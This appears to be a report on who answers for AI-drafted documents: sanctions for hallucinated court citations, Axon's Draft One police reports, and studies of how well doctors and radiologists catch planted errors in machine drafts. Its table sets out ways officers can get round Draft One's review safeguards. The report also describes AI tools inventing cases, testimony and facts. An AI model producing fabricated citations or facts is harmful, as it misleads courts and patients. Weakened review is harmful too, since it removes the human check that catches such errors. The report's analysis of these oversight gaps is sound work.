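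Good faith does not excuse a signer who failed to check. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises* (1991), a publisher accused a one-man competitor of copying its trade directory. The publisher planted false entries to catch copyists, and claimed that ten of them had appeared in the competitor's directory. The judge's law clerk spent an hour phoning the businesses and found that nine of the ten entries contained no false information. The publisher had compiled its list carelessly. The trial court dismissed the suit and ordered the publisher to pay $13,865.66. The Supreme Court held that the publisher, which had signed the papers, had a duty to make an objectively reasonable inquiry before signing, even if it had not acted in bad faith.

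Whether an inquiry is reasonable depends on the situation. The magistrate in that case did not blame the publisher's lawyers for the first application, because they had to act fast and relied on an experienced client's account of the facts. A lawyer would struggle to use that excuse for a false citation, because anyone can look one up in minutes.

The duty is also personal. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a lawyer had alleged forgery without investigating it properly, and the trial judge made his firm pay half of a $100,000 sanction. The Supreme Court reversed that part, holding that the judge could not sanction the firm. Justice Scalia wrote that signers have a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to check what they sign, and cannot leave it to a trusted subordinate or a partner, because by signing they represent that they have applied their own judgment.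 Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that firms at risk of sanctions would monitor their lawyers better. Since the 1993 amendment, a court may sanction any lawyer, firm or party responsible for a violation, and must hold the firm jointly responsible unless the circumstances are exceptional.

An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the other side and wait 21 days. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the document in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. A judge can act without waiting, but must first order the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. The sanction must be no more severe than deterrence requires. It can be a reprimand, compulsory training, a fine or, in some cases, the opponent's legal fees.

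### Lawyers who signed what a colleague got from ChatGPT

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known case of invented citations, the lawyer who signed the brief had not used the software. A New York lawyer researched the brief with ChatGPT, which made up several cases. He could not practise in that federal court, so a colleague signed it without reading any of the cases. Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. The standard in Rule 11 is "existing law", and Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the judge's reasoning that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

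In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the federal court for the Northern District of Alabama distinguished the roles more fully. Lawyers from the firm Butler Snow, defending a former state prisons commissioner against a prisoner's lawsuit, filed two motions containing five false citations, and the prisoner's side noticed.

| Who | Part in the motions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Reeves, partner | Got the citations from ChatGPT and added them unchecked | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to licensing authorities |
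| William Cranford, who worked under him | Drafted, signed and filed both motions; checked Reeves's additions only for grammar and typing errors | The same |
| William Lunsford, head of the practice group | Let Cranford put his name on both; briefly scanned one and did not review the other | The same |
| Two other lawyers | Their names appeared on a motion, but they had no part in preparing it | No sanction |
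| Butler Snow | Had warned its lawyers about AI and required permission and checks | No sanction |

Cranford told the court that he did not normally check citations added by his supervisors, and Lunsford had not expected him to. Judge Manasco found that even a spot check would have exposed the problem. Reeves asked her not to punish his colleagues for his error, but she held that Cranford and Lunsford had each failed in a duty of their own. The firm pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points. She called that "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanctions on that basis.

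Rule 11 did not apply to these motions, apparently through an oversight by its drafters. It excludes motions about discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), and the discovery rules gave Manasco no basis for punishing false statements of law. She had to use the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, a higher standard than the reckless disregard that is enough under the False Claims Act. She found that the conduct of all three lawyers met this standard, because Reeves had ignored repeated warnings and the other two had made no effort to verify anything.

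The higher standard probably helped Butler Snow, because under Rule 11 the firm would have shared responsibility unless the circumstances were exceptional. Manasco instead judged the firm on its own conduct. Butler Snow had warned all its lawyers in June 2023 that AI output could look well researched and be wholly wrong. After the errors came to light, it paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in earlier filings. The 28 lawyers who checked them found no other fabricated citations.

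Butler Snow had already taken some of the steps the American Bar Association recommends in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). The opinion advises managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI, and supervisors to make sure staff are trained and follow the rules. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, but lawyers must review AI output for false citations before giving it to a court. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules of professional conduct. In the Alabama case, the firm's policy protected the firm but not Lunsford, who had never asked anyone to verify the citations.

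### Ayinde and the English courts

England has no Rule 11, but its courts can order lawyers to pay costs they have wasted, refer them to a regulator, or start proceedings for contempt. The High Court's *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) dealt with two cases together. In the first, a trainee barrister signed a homeless man's claim against a London council. The claim cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's solicitor asked for copies, the man's legal team sent a reply, drafted by the barrister, that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

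The barrister denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. In the High Court's view, either she had cited false cases deliberately or her denial was untrue, and each would be contempt of court. The court referred her to her regulator but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were unanswered questions about her supervision.

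The court judged her colleagues by what each had known and done. It cleared the paralegal who had emailed the council, because she had passed every question to the barrister or her supervisor. It referred the supervising solicitor to his regulator. The law centre did not routinely check barristers' citations, but the court focused on his inadequate response to the council's warning and on how he had satisfied himself that the barrister was competent.

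In the second case, a man claiming £89.4 million did his own legal research with AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge hearing the application. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were false, which ruled out contempt, but still referred him to his regulator. It held that the duty to check research against an authoritative source applies equally to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI-assisted work. It also warned managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers that in future cases the court could ask what they had done to prevent such errors.

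### Decisions in 2026

In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. The decision is still consistent with a nondelegable duty, because a judge can find a breach and decide that no penalty is needed. But it gives local lawyers who receive a brief late some hope of leniency.

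The penalties can also be much heavier than the fines of 2023. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer responsible for the false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In a Florida appeal, the court fined a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 fabrications and referred him to the state bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

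AI tools sometimes invent facts rather than law in court documents. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT made up police testimony. This is similar to an AI scribe inventing a physical examination, except that courts keep an official record of testimony and few clinics have a comparable record of examinations.

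Public lawyers make these errors too. In November, two High Court judges in England called a senior crown prosecutor's explanation for citing an imaginary case "unsatisfactory". The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes the Guardian's understanding that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. If so, lawyers can pick up an invented case without choosing to use AI.

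### When the signature is a judge's

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit in an opinion containing invented quotations and misreported outcomes. Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

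Both judges explained themselves in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published them that October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual review. Neither judge had used the software himself, so each was in much the same position as Cranford, with his name on a document that nobody had properly checked.

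Neals then put his chambers' ban on generative AI into writing. Wingate added a second independent review of drafts and required staff to attach printed copies of the cases cited. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts had issued interim guidance to all federal courts at the end of July 2025. It permits AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. Under the guidance, users should verify the output, and each court sets its own policy.

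Rule 11 does not bind judges, and people harmed by a ruling generally cannot sue the judge for damages. They can ask the judge to correct the ruling, or appeal it. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint with the chief judge of the regional appeals court. A council of judges can then reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning the judge new cases, but only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment. The chief judge can close a complaint if the accused judge has already taken appropriate corrective action, so a judge who quickly withdraws a bad order may face no penalty.

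Judges also sign orders that lawyers have drafted for them. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge had signed a divorce order, prepared by the husband's lawyer, that relied on nonexistent cases. The state's Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500, but did not penalise the judge.

### Why courts catch more than clinics

In a lawsuit, the opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes. The council's solicitor in *Ayinde* and the prisoner's lawyers in Alabama were both opposing the document they had received. By contrast, a family doctor who receives a specialist's letter wants to treat the patient and normally assumes that the letter is right.

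The checker can also consult published judgments. These are available to both sides and to the judge, so it is easy to show that a cited case is missing from them. A medical consultation, by contrast, leaves no public record to check a note against.

A court can act before anyone is harmed. A lawyer breaks Rule 11 by presenting a document without a reasonable inquiry, even if the judge spots the false citation at once and it changes nothing. A negligence claim over a medical note would fail without harm. Medical regulators don't need proof of harm, but they seldom see the notes.

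These advantages are greatest when a cited case does not exist. A real case that does not support the argument takes longer to expose, because somebody has to read it. Personal statements are harder still to check. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible. The Court of Appeal condemned the method, but no public database could have shown which feelings were hers. Much legal work, such as private advice to a client, also has no opponent checking it.

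### Whether sanctions have reduced the errors

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the standard count in a public database of court decisions. The database contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, as updated on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that writes about legal AI. It had contained 129 around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*.

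Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out false citations that no court discussed, so the true number is higher. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, so the total greatly overstates the number of lawyers involved. British counts are smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, includes both suspected and confirmed cases. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

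Judge Manasco thought the growing number of cases showed that fines and public embarrassment did not deter lawyers. These penalties have clearly not stopped the errors, but counting cases cannot establish how many there would have been without sanctions. Use of AI has also grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates used it at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. If lawyers now file many more AI-assisted documents, the share with invented citations could have fallen while the number of such documents rose.

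Judges may also be finding more of the errors that were always there. Rule 11's history shows that a count of cases can mislead. Berman and colleagues quote a scholar who found about 25 reported cases in the 45 years before the 1983 amendment and at least 6,000 in the ten years after it. The increase came mostly from the amendment, which made sanctions easier to obtain, rather than from a sudden rise in carelessness. Many lawyers began using sanctions as a weapon, so the 1993 version added the 21-day warning.

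Sanctions probably have the least effect on people who represent themselves, because they have no licence to lose and are unlikely to have read about earlier cases. Some courts now state the duty more explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change to state court rules, apparently Florida's, that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Lawyers cannot safely rely on specialist research software instead of checking. A 2025 study cited in the same article found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in leading products, though newer versions may do better.

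To test sanctions more fairly, researchers could take random samples of documents filed in different years and check every citation, including those no opponent challenged. This would be far easier than auditing signed medical notes, because the filings and the cases they cite are usually public.

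## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

A police officer who signs an AI-drafted report often has a body-camera recording to check it against, whereas few doctors have a recording of a visit months later. Axon, the American company that dominates the body-camera market, also sells Draft One, software that turns the cameras' audio into the narrative part of a police report. In Michigan, a small but growing number of departments now use AI for reports, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

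The law professor Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. Long before trial, the report can influence whether there is enough evidence for an arrest, whether a judge keeps the suspect in jail, and what plea bargain the prosecutor offers. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so in most cases nobody questions the officer about the report under oath.

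### How Draft One writes a report

According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), an officer can request a draft five minutes after the recording stops. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. A language model then writes the narrative from a machine transcript of the audio, in the first person unless the department changes that setting.

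Draft One does not use the video. An Axon product manager told ASIS International, an association for security professionals, that audio usually gives a fuller account of an incident than video, especially when the incident is minor and the officer arrives afterwards to interview people. Audio is less informative about a struggle or a search, so Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see. If an officer says that a driver smells of alcohol, the draft can include the remark, but the recording can confirm only that the officer said it.

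The officer can also type or dictate extra details for the model to include before it writes the draft. Where the audio lacks something the narrative needs, Draft One can leave a marked blank. The officer can't submit the report while a blank remains, but can delete it without supplying the missing detail. Leaving a blank is still safer than filling the gap with a plausible guess, as one AI scribe did when it invented an aspirin allergy.

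Before submitting a report, officers type their names under an acknowledgement. In the default version, they affirm that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it accurately represents their recollection, and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Departments can change this text. Officers who paste the narrative into another company's records system can copy up to half of it, in short pieces, before the drafting software displays the acknowledgement.

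Draft One displays the transcript beside the draft, but some officers may be unable to play the recording. When a department creates a new category of user, the default settings let those users read transcripts but not view or hear the footage. An officer with these settings could check the draft only against the transcript, which may contain the same misheard word.

### Squirrels and other safeguards

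Axon offers departments several settings meant to make officers read their drafts or to keep the software out of serious cases.

| Setting | What it does | How an officer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | Inserts absurd sentences that the officer must remove before submitting the report | Skim for nonsense |
| Minimum change | Requires or recommends changing 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the words | Move or delete words, or fill in the blanks |
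| Blocked incidents | Prevents drafts for chosen types of incident, and by default for felonies and arrests | Enter a less serious incident, although the audit trail would show the change |

Axon's software deliberately adds errors to a draft after the officer has previewed it, so an officer who reads only the preview will miss them. One of Axon's examples is a sentence about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. An officer who removes these errors has at least scanned the final text, but may not have checked whether a suspect said "I did" or "I didn't".

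Inserting a wrong street name would test an officer's attention better than inserting a squirrel, but it would be more dangerous, because a software fault could leave a false but believable fact in a criminal case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained records in which Axon told a Colorado police department about such a fault, a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

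Some departments use these checks. In Utah, one official told the Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that officers had to remove errors deliberately inserted in the draft, add at least 10 percent of the text themselves and sign that they had reviewed the report. Axon's change counter is less demanding because it also counts deleted and rearranged words. According to an investigation by the journalist Tekendra Parmar, discussed in Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025), other departments had turned safeguards off and did not disclose their use of AI. Axon can therefore accurately advertise a safeguard that a particular department does not use.

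### Drafts that used to disappear

Until December 2025, Draft One did not keep its drafts. An officer who pasted the text into another records system and closed the browser tab left no copy of the original draft. An Axon product manager explained at a public discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defence, which could include a draft that contradicted the signed report.

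In July 2025, EFF argued that this design made it impossible to tell whether an officer or the software had written a false sentence, or whether officers edited their drafts at all. At the public discussion, another Axon manager had defended the design by pointing out that police don't have to save every version of a report they type in a word processor. EFF rejected the comparison because a typed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines a company's software-generated text with an officer's edits. EFF has the better argument, because the dispute is about whether the officer or the software introduced an error.

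The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports made with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 written over about four months, because it required a disclosure sentence and could search for it.

Axon has since added a setting that stores the original draft, and by May 2026 its guide also described a usage report covering every officer in a department. EFF's criticism is therefore partly out of date, but the storage setting is off by default. It saves only the original draft, not the officer's later edits, though anyone can compare that draft with the signed report.

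Even a stored draft does not always show where an error came from. It includes the details that the officer typed or dictated beforehand, and Axon does not keep those separately. The audit trail records only that the officer supplied details. If the draft describes a threat that nobody can hear on the recording, the model may have invented it or the officer may have entered it.

### California's SB 524 and Utah's law

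Since 1 January 2026, California's *Penal Code section 13663* has required police to keep the first draft of a report written with AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that created the section, SB 524, on 10 October 2025. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and two police organisations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 524*.

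The law requires each department to have a policy that AI-drafted reports name the program and carry a prominent notice that AI wrote all or part of the text. The officer must sign to verify that he or she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage the software drew on. The bill's June 2025 version placed the audit duty on the program, but the final law places it on the department, so the department is responsible for a missing log even if the vendor's software was at fault.

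Under the California rule, a draft does not count as the officer's statement until the officer signs the final report. Suppose the draft records that a driver refused a search, and the signed report records that he agreed. American courts usually let a lawyer challenge witnesses with their own earlier statements that contradict their testimony, but the officer has not made a contradictory statement under this rule merely by receiving a draft and changing it. The driver's lawyer could still ask why the officer made the change, and play the recording. No public decision has settled how far such questioning can go.

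The law has gaps. It defines AI as systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, which seems to exclude a chatbot that turns typed notes into a report. It defines a first draft as one "produced solely by artificial intelligence", so a department might argue that a draft containing the officer's typed details does not qualify. That argument looks weak, because it would exempt many Draft One reports from the rule. The section also sets no penalty and does not keep a report out of court if the department broke the rules.

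Utah acted earlier than California but requires less. S.B. 180, in force since May 2025, requires departments to have an AI policy and reports to carry a disclaimer. According to the Utah Legislature, the author must also certify that they read the report and reviewed it for accuracy. The listed requirements do not include keeping the draft or an audit trail. If an officer reads a report carefully but misses an error, the certification in Utah is still true, while in California the officer has honestly signed an untrue statement about the facts.

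As of October 2025, only these two states required police to disclose that AI had helped write a report, according to the Kiowa County Press. In 2026, Utah's *S.B. 205* proposed extending the disclaimer and certification requirements from generative AI to other AI technology. A different version of the bill would require departments to post their AI policies online.

Most of the evidence of compliance in California consists of policies. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* repeats the statute's requirements for staff. The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an order from December 2025, authorises no generative AI for writing reports. Fresno, which used Draft One, was preparing for the law when KVPR (2025) reported on it in October 2025. These sources do not show whether officers read their drafts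 or whether all departments that use Draft One have turned on the storage setting, and no audit of either appears to be public.

### When the officer testifies

Suppose a signed report describes a suspect threatening an officer, but the recording contains no such threat. The officer may have lied. The software may have added the threat, or attributed a bystander's words to the suspect, without the officer noticing. Or the officer may have read the false sentence and come to remember the threat, and may testify to it sincerely in court.

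An officer who knowingly puts a false statement about a crime in a report can face prosecution and may never be a credible witness again, while a careless officer may only need more training. Before SB 524 became law, EFF warned that an officer caught in a contradiction could blame the AI and admit to poor editing rather than lying. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, discussed the same possibility with Murphy and O'Brien (2024) in *Cops are using AI to write reports*.

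A stored draft would make this excuse easier to test. If the threat is missing from the first draft, the officer added it later and cannot blame the software. If it is there, the officer at least failed to remove it, but the draft alone does not show whether the officer noticed it.

An altered memory is harder to expose because the officer believes it. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details significantly impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they perceived it, especially among people who identified strongly with the police. Actively looking for errors or watching body-camera footage largely reduced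 these effects.

Participants knew the incident only from a written summary, so an officer who was there might be less likely to be misled by a false detail. But officers often reread their reports before testifying, sometimes months later, when they may remember the report more clearly than the event. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, considers memory contamination a problem that technology cannot solve, even in theory.

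The COPS Office, which supports local policing within the US Justice Department, reports that users value drafts for capturing speech the officer did not notice or does not remember hearing. An Oklahoma City sergeant told Murphy and O'Brien about such a detail in his own draft. The detail may well be right, and the recording can confirm it. But an officer who signs Axon's default acknowledgement attests that the report accurately represents their *recollection*, even though part of it comes only from the software. Departments could fix this by changing the wording to distinguish what the officer remembers from what the officer confirmed on the recording.

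### Confirmed errors

The most serious confirmed error in a Draft One report comes from King County, Washington, where, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, a report placed an officer at a scene where he had not been. In a September 2024 memo, the county's chief deputy prosecutor, Daniel Clark, warned that the consequences would be devastating if an officer testified to such an error.

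In a better-known example, a draft report from Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog because the software had picked up dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). Police had staged the traffic stop to demonstrate the software to reporters, according to MotorBiscuit, so the draft was not evidence against anyone. An Oklahoma City detective has defended these tools by saying that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard", but the Heber City draft shows that a microphone can also pick up speech unrelated to the incident.

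Even newer systems that analyse video as well as audio still have difficulty attributing speech to the right person. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested several of them on 27 British body-camera recordings totalling 118 minutes. The best system overall attributed 27.7 percent of utterances to the wrong speaker, and the recordings did not support 13.6 percent of the events it described. The study did not test Draft One, and it used public footage that over-represents severe incidents, so these are not error rates for ordinary police reports. In a police report, a bystander's words attributed to a suspect could be read as a confession.

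No court appears to have ruled publicly on whether a Draft One report is reliable enough to use as evidence. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, criticised a related practice in a case about immigration agents' use of force. A body-camera video showed an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from a short description and some images. In a footnote, Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT in this way undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the footage. Her remark concerned a general-purpose chatbot and does not bind other courts.

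### Supervisors, prosecutors and police chiefs

In most departments, a supervisor approves the officer's report. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues tested this second check by asking 92 experienced supervisors to rate 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors could not tell which reports involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted ones lower for accuracy but approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22 percent.

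The accuracy ratings measured supervisors' impressions, not errors confirmed against recordings. Because the researchers compared several qualities, one difference of this size is more likely to have arisen by chance, although all the differences pointed the same way. The approval rates are more worrying for anyone relying on supervisors, who rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved them at the same rate as the others. Lower completeness is to be expected from software that works only from audio.

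In a 2024 memo, King County's prosecutors refused to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance, even if an officer had reviewed it. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) identifies theirs as the first American prosecutors' office to announce such a refusal publicly. Officers there sign their reports under penalty of perjury, but Clark argued that some errors are so small that officers will miss them (EFF, 2024). The memo left open whether the office would accept AI-assisted reports once the products improve. The refusal depends on disclosure, since a prosecutor is unlikely to recognise an AI-assisted report that isn't labelled.

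Axon tells its critics that the use of Draft One is visible at every stage and that officers stay involved in decisions. A police spokesperson in Boulder, Colorado, addressed responsibility more directly, telling Westword that the officer who writes a report remains entirely responsible for it. Officers in Aurora, Colorado, typically paste the draft into a Word document and revise it before transferring it to the records system, so Axon's audit trail doesn't include their corrections.

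### Whether the software saves time

Axon's main argument for Draft One is speed. The company claims on its website that the tool halves the time needed to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Adams tested it in a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, published as *No Man’s Hand* (2024). The time between starting and filing a report was not meaningfully shorter for officers with access to the tool than for those without it.

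Officers nevertheless felt that the software made them faster. Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who worked on the study, suggested in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that the work seemed quicker because it took less thought. He believes that checking and correcting drafts used up the time officers might have saved, and that they still had other data to enter. If so, a department could save time by letting officers check less, but that would defeat the purpose of the signature.

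A trial in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar result. According to EFF, the deputy chief there noted that the software missed anything an officer saw but did not mention aloud. Axon reported much larger savings, telling Proof News that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes per report. Axon based this figure on departments' experiences, not on a comparison with officers who lacked the software.

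Both trials used the version available in 2024, and a newer one may do better. Recent experience with Form One, another Axon product, which fills in names, number plates and other details on police forms, is not encouraging. Lafayette's officers tested an early version for seven months and complained of frequent mistakes, according to emails obtained by Forbes and described in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). One officer wrote that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes because he had to correct so many errors.

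## How well people check machine drafts

Lafayette's officers noticed the mistakes in their forms. The rules on signing hospital notes, court filings and police reports rely on people doing the same with longer drafts, where a mistake can be much harder to see than a wrong number plate. When researchers tested this by giving people texts with known errors, the share they caught ranged from about a quarter to more than nine in ten. People did best when they knew they were looking for errors and could find them from the text alone.

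### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

In the experiment closest to signing an AI-drafted note, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 messages like those patients send through an online portal, each with an AI-drafted reply (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes serious errors in four of the replies. One had the wrong name for a drug, and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

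In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors checked AI-generated replies, four of which contained errors. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty replies, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five caught the error involving ketoacidosis.

Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent each faulty reply without editing it. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the reply and still left the error in. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor who edited a draft found the error in it.

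After using the tool, 90 percent of the doctors said they trusted its performance, 75 percent thought its drafts were safe to use and 70 percent thought they were accurate, although most of the doctors had let through two or more errors.

The experiment tested only twenty doctors from one hospital system, and some may have read less carefully because no real patient was at risk. The task also differed from signing a visit note. To catch the ketoacidosis, a doctor had to recognise a dangerous condition from a stranger's message, while someone signing a note only has to know what happened in the room. But the doctors in the experiment could compare the draft with the patient's message, while someone signing a note often has only memory to check it against.

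In practice, clinicians reject many AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that overall use of the drafts was 19.4 percent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them. This is only partly reassuring, because doctors who reject badly written drafts may still trust polished ones.

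In a malpractice case, the defence could cite the experiment to argue that most doctors would have missed the same error. But a court can still find a common lapse negligent, as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

### Radiologists who knew they were looking for mistakes

Some radiologists have done far better than Biro's doctors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an early test by Gertz and colleagues in which senior radiologists caught almost nine in ten of the errors planted in a set of 200 reports.

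Two experiments had more mixed results. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested 12 radiologists in China on 100 reports, half of which contained planted errors such as "fracture" for "no fracture". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, used real errors instead. Their three radiologists got credit for finding an error only if they also assigned it to the right category.

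There is less evidence on clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures. In one data set of clinical texts, each with one error or none, one physician was right about whether a text contained an error 81 percent of the time, and another 69 percent. In *CARE* (2026), Bedi and colleagues studied clinicians reviewing a summary with the source document beside them. Fox and colleagues regard the result as an optimistic upper limit for catching omissions.

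| Experiment | Reviewers | Text | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors | AI-drafted messages to patients | About a third |
| Gertz and colleagues | Radiologists | Radiology reports | 89% by seniors, 80% by less senior colleagues |
| Shen and colleagues | Radiologists | Emergency radiology reports | 69% to 94% by seniors and attendings (the middle rank), 52% and 53% by residents |
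| Wang and colleagues | Three radiologists | Radiology reports | 67%, 53% and 45%, from the most to the least experienced |
| *CARE* | Clinicians with the source document | Medical summaries | 50% of omissions |

The radiologists had advantages that people signing notes rarely have. Their only task was to find errors, and every report in the test by Wang and colleagues contained at least one, compared with 4.6 percent of the 95,582 ordinary reports from the same hospital. The errors were also visible within the text, for example when the findings described a clear fracture line but the conclusion said there was no definite fracture. Leaving a penicillin allergy out of a visit note creates no such contradiction.

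Wang's radiologists spent an average of 56 to 68 seconds on each report, and even the most experienced missed or misclassified a third of the errors. A doctor who signs a much longer note after five seconds is unlikely to do as well.

All the radiology reports in these tests came from people, so the high scores do not show how carefully radiologists would read a machine's draft.

### Why people accept a wrong draft

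Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

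The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. All of them had the image in front of them, which is better evidence than a doctor's memory of a conversation. But the AI system was fictional, and reading a mammogram takes more interpretation than remembering whether an examination took place, so these percentages are not a reliable estimate of how well doctors check notes.

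People may follow an AI system's wrong advice even after being told that the system is unreliable. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, did so.

However, a study of breast screening suggests that people whose job is to give a second opinion can be quite willing to overrule software. In many screening programmes, a second reader examines each mammogram after the first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI with human first readers. When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the second would reach the right decision were about twice as high if the first was AI. But second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with AI as first reader, at 80.8 percent compared with 85.0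 percent, because the AI raised more false alarms.

Fluent writing may make drafts more persuasive. Sarah Matt, the physician who described the hypothetical malpractice case, told Shryock, "Errors that look right get signed." *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that a language model's confident prose increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

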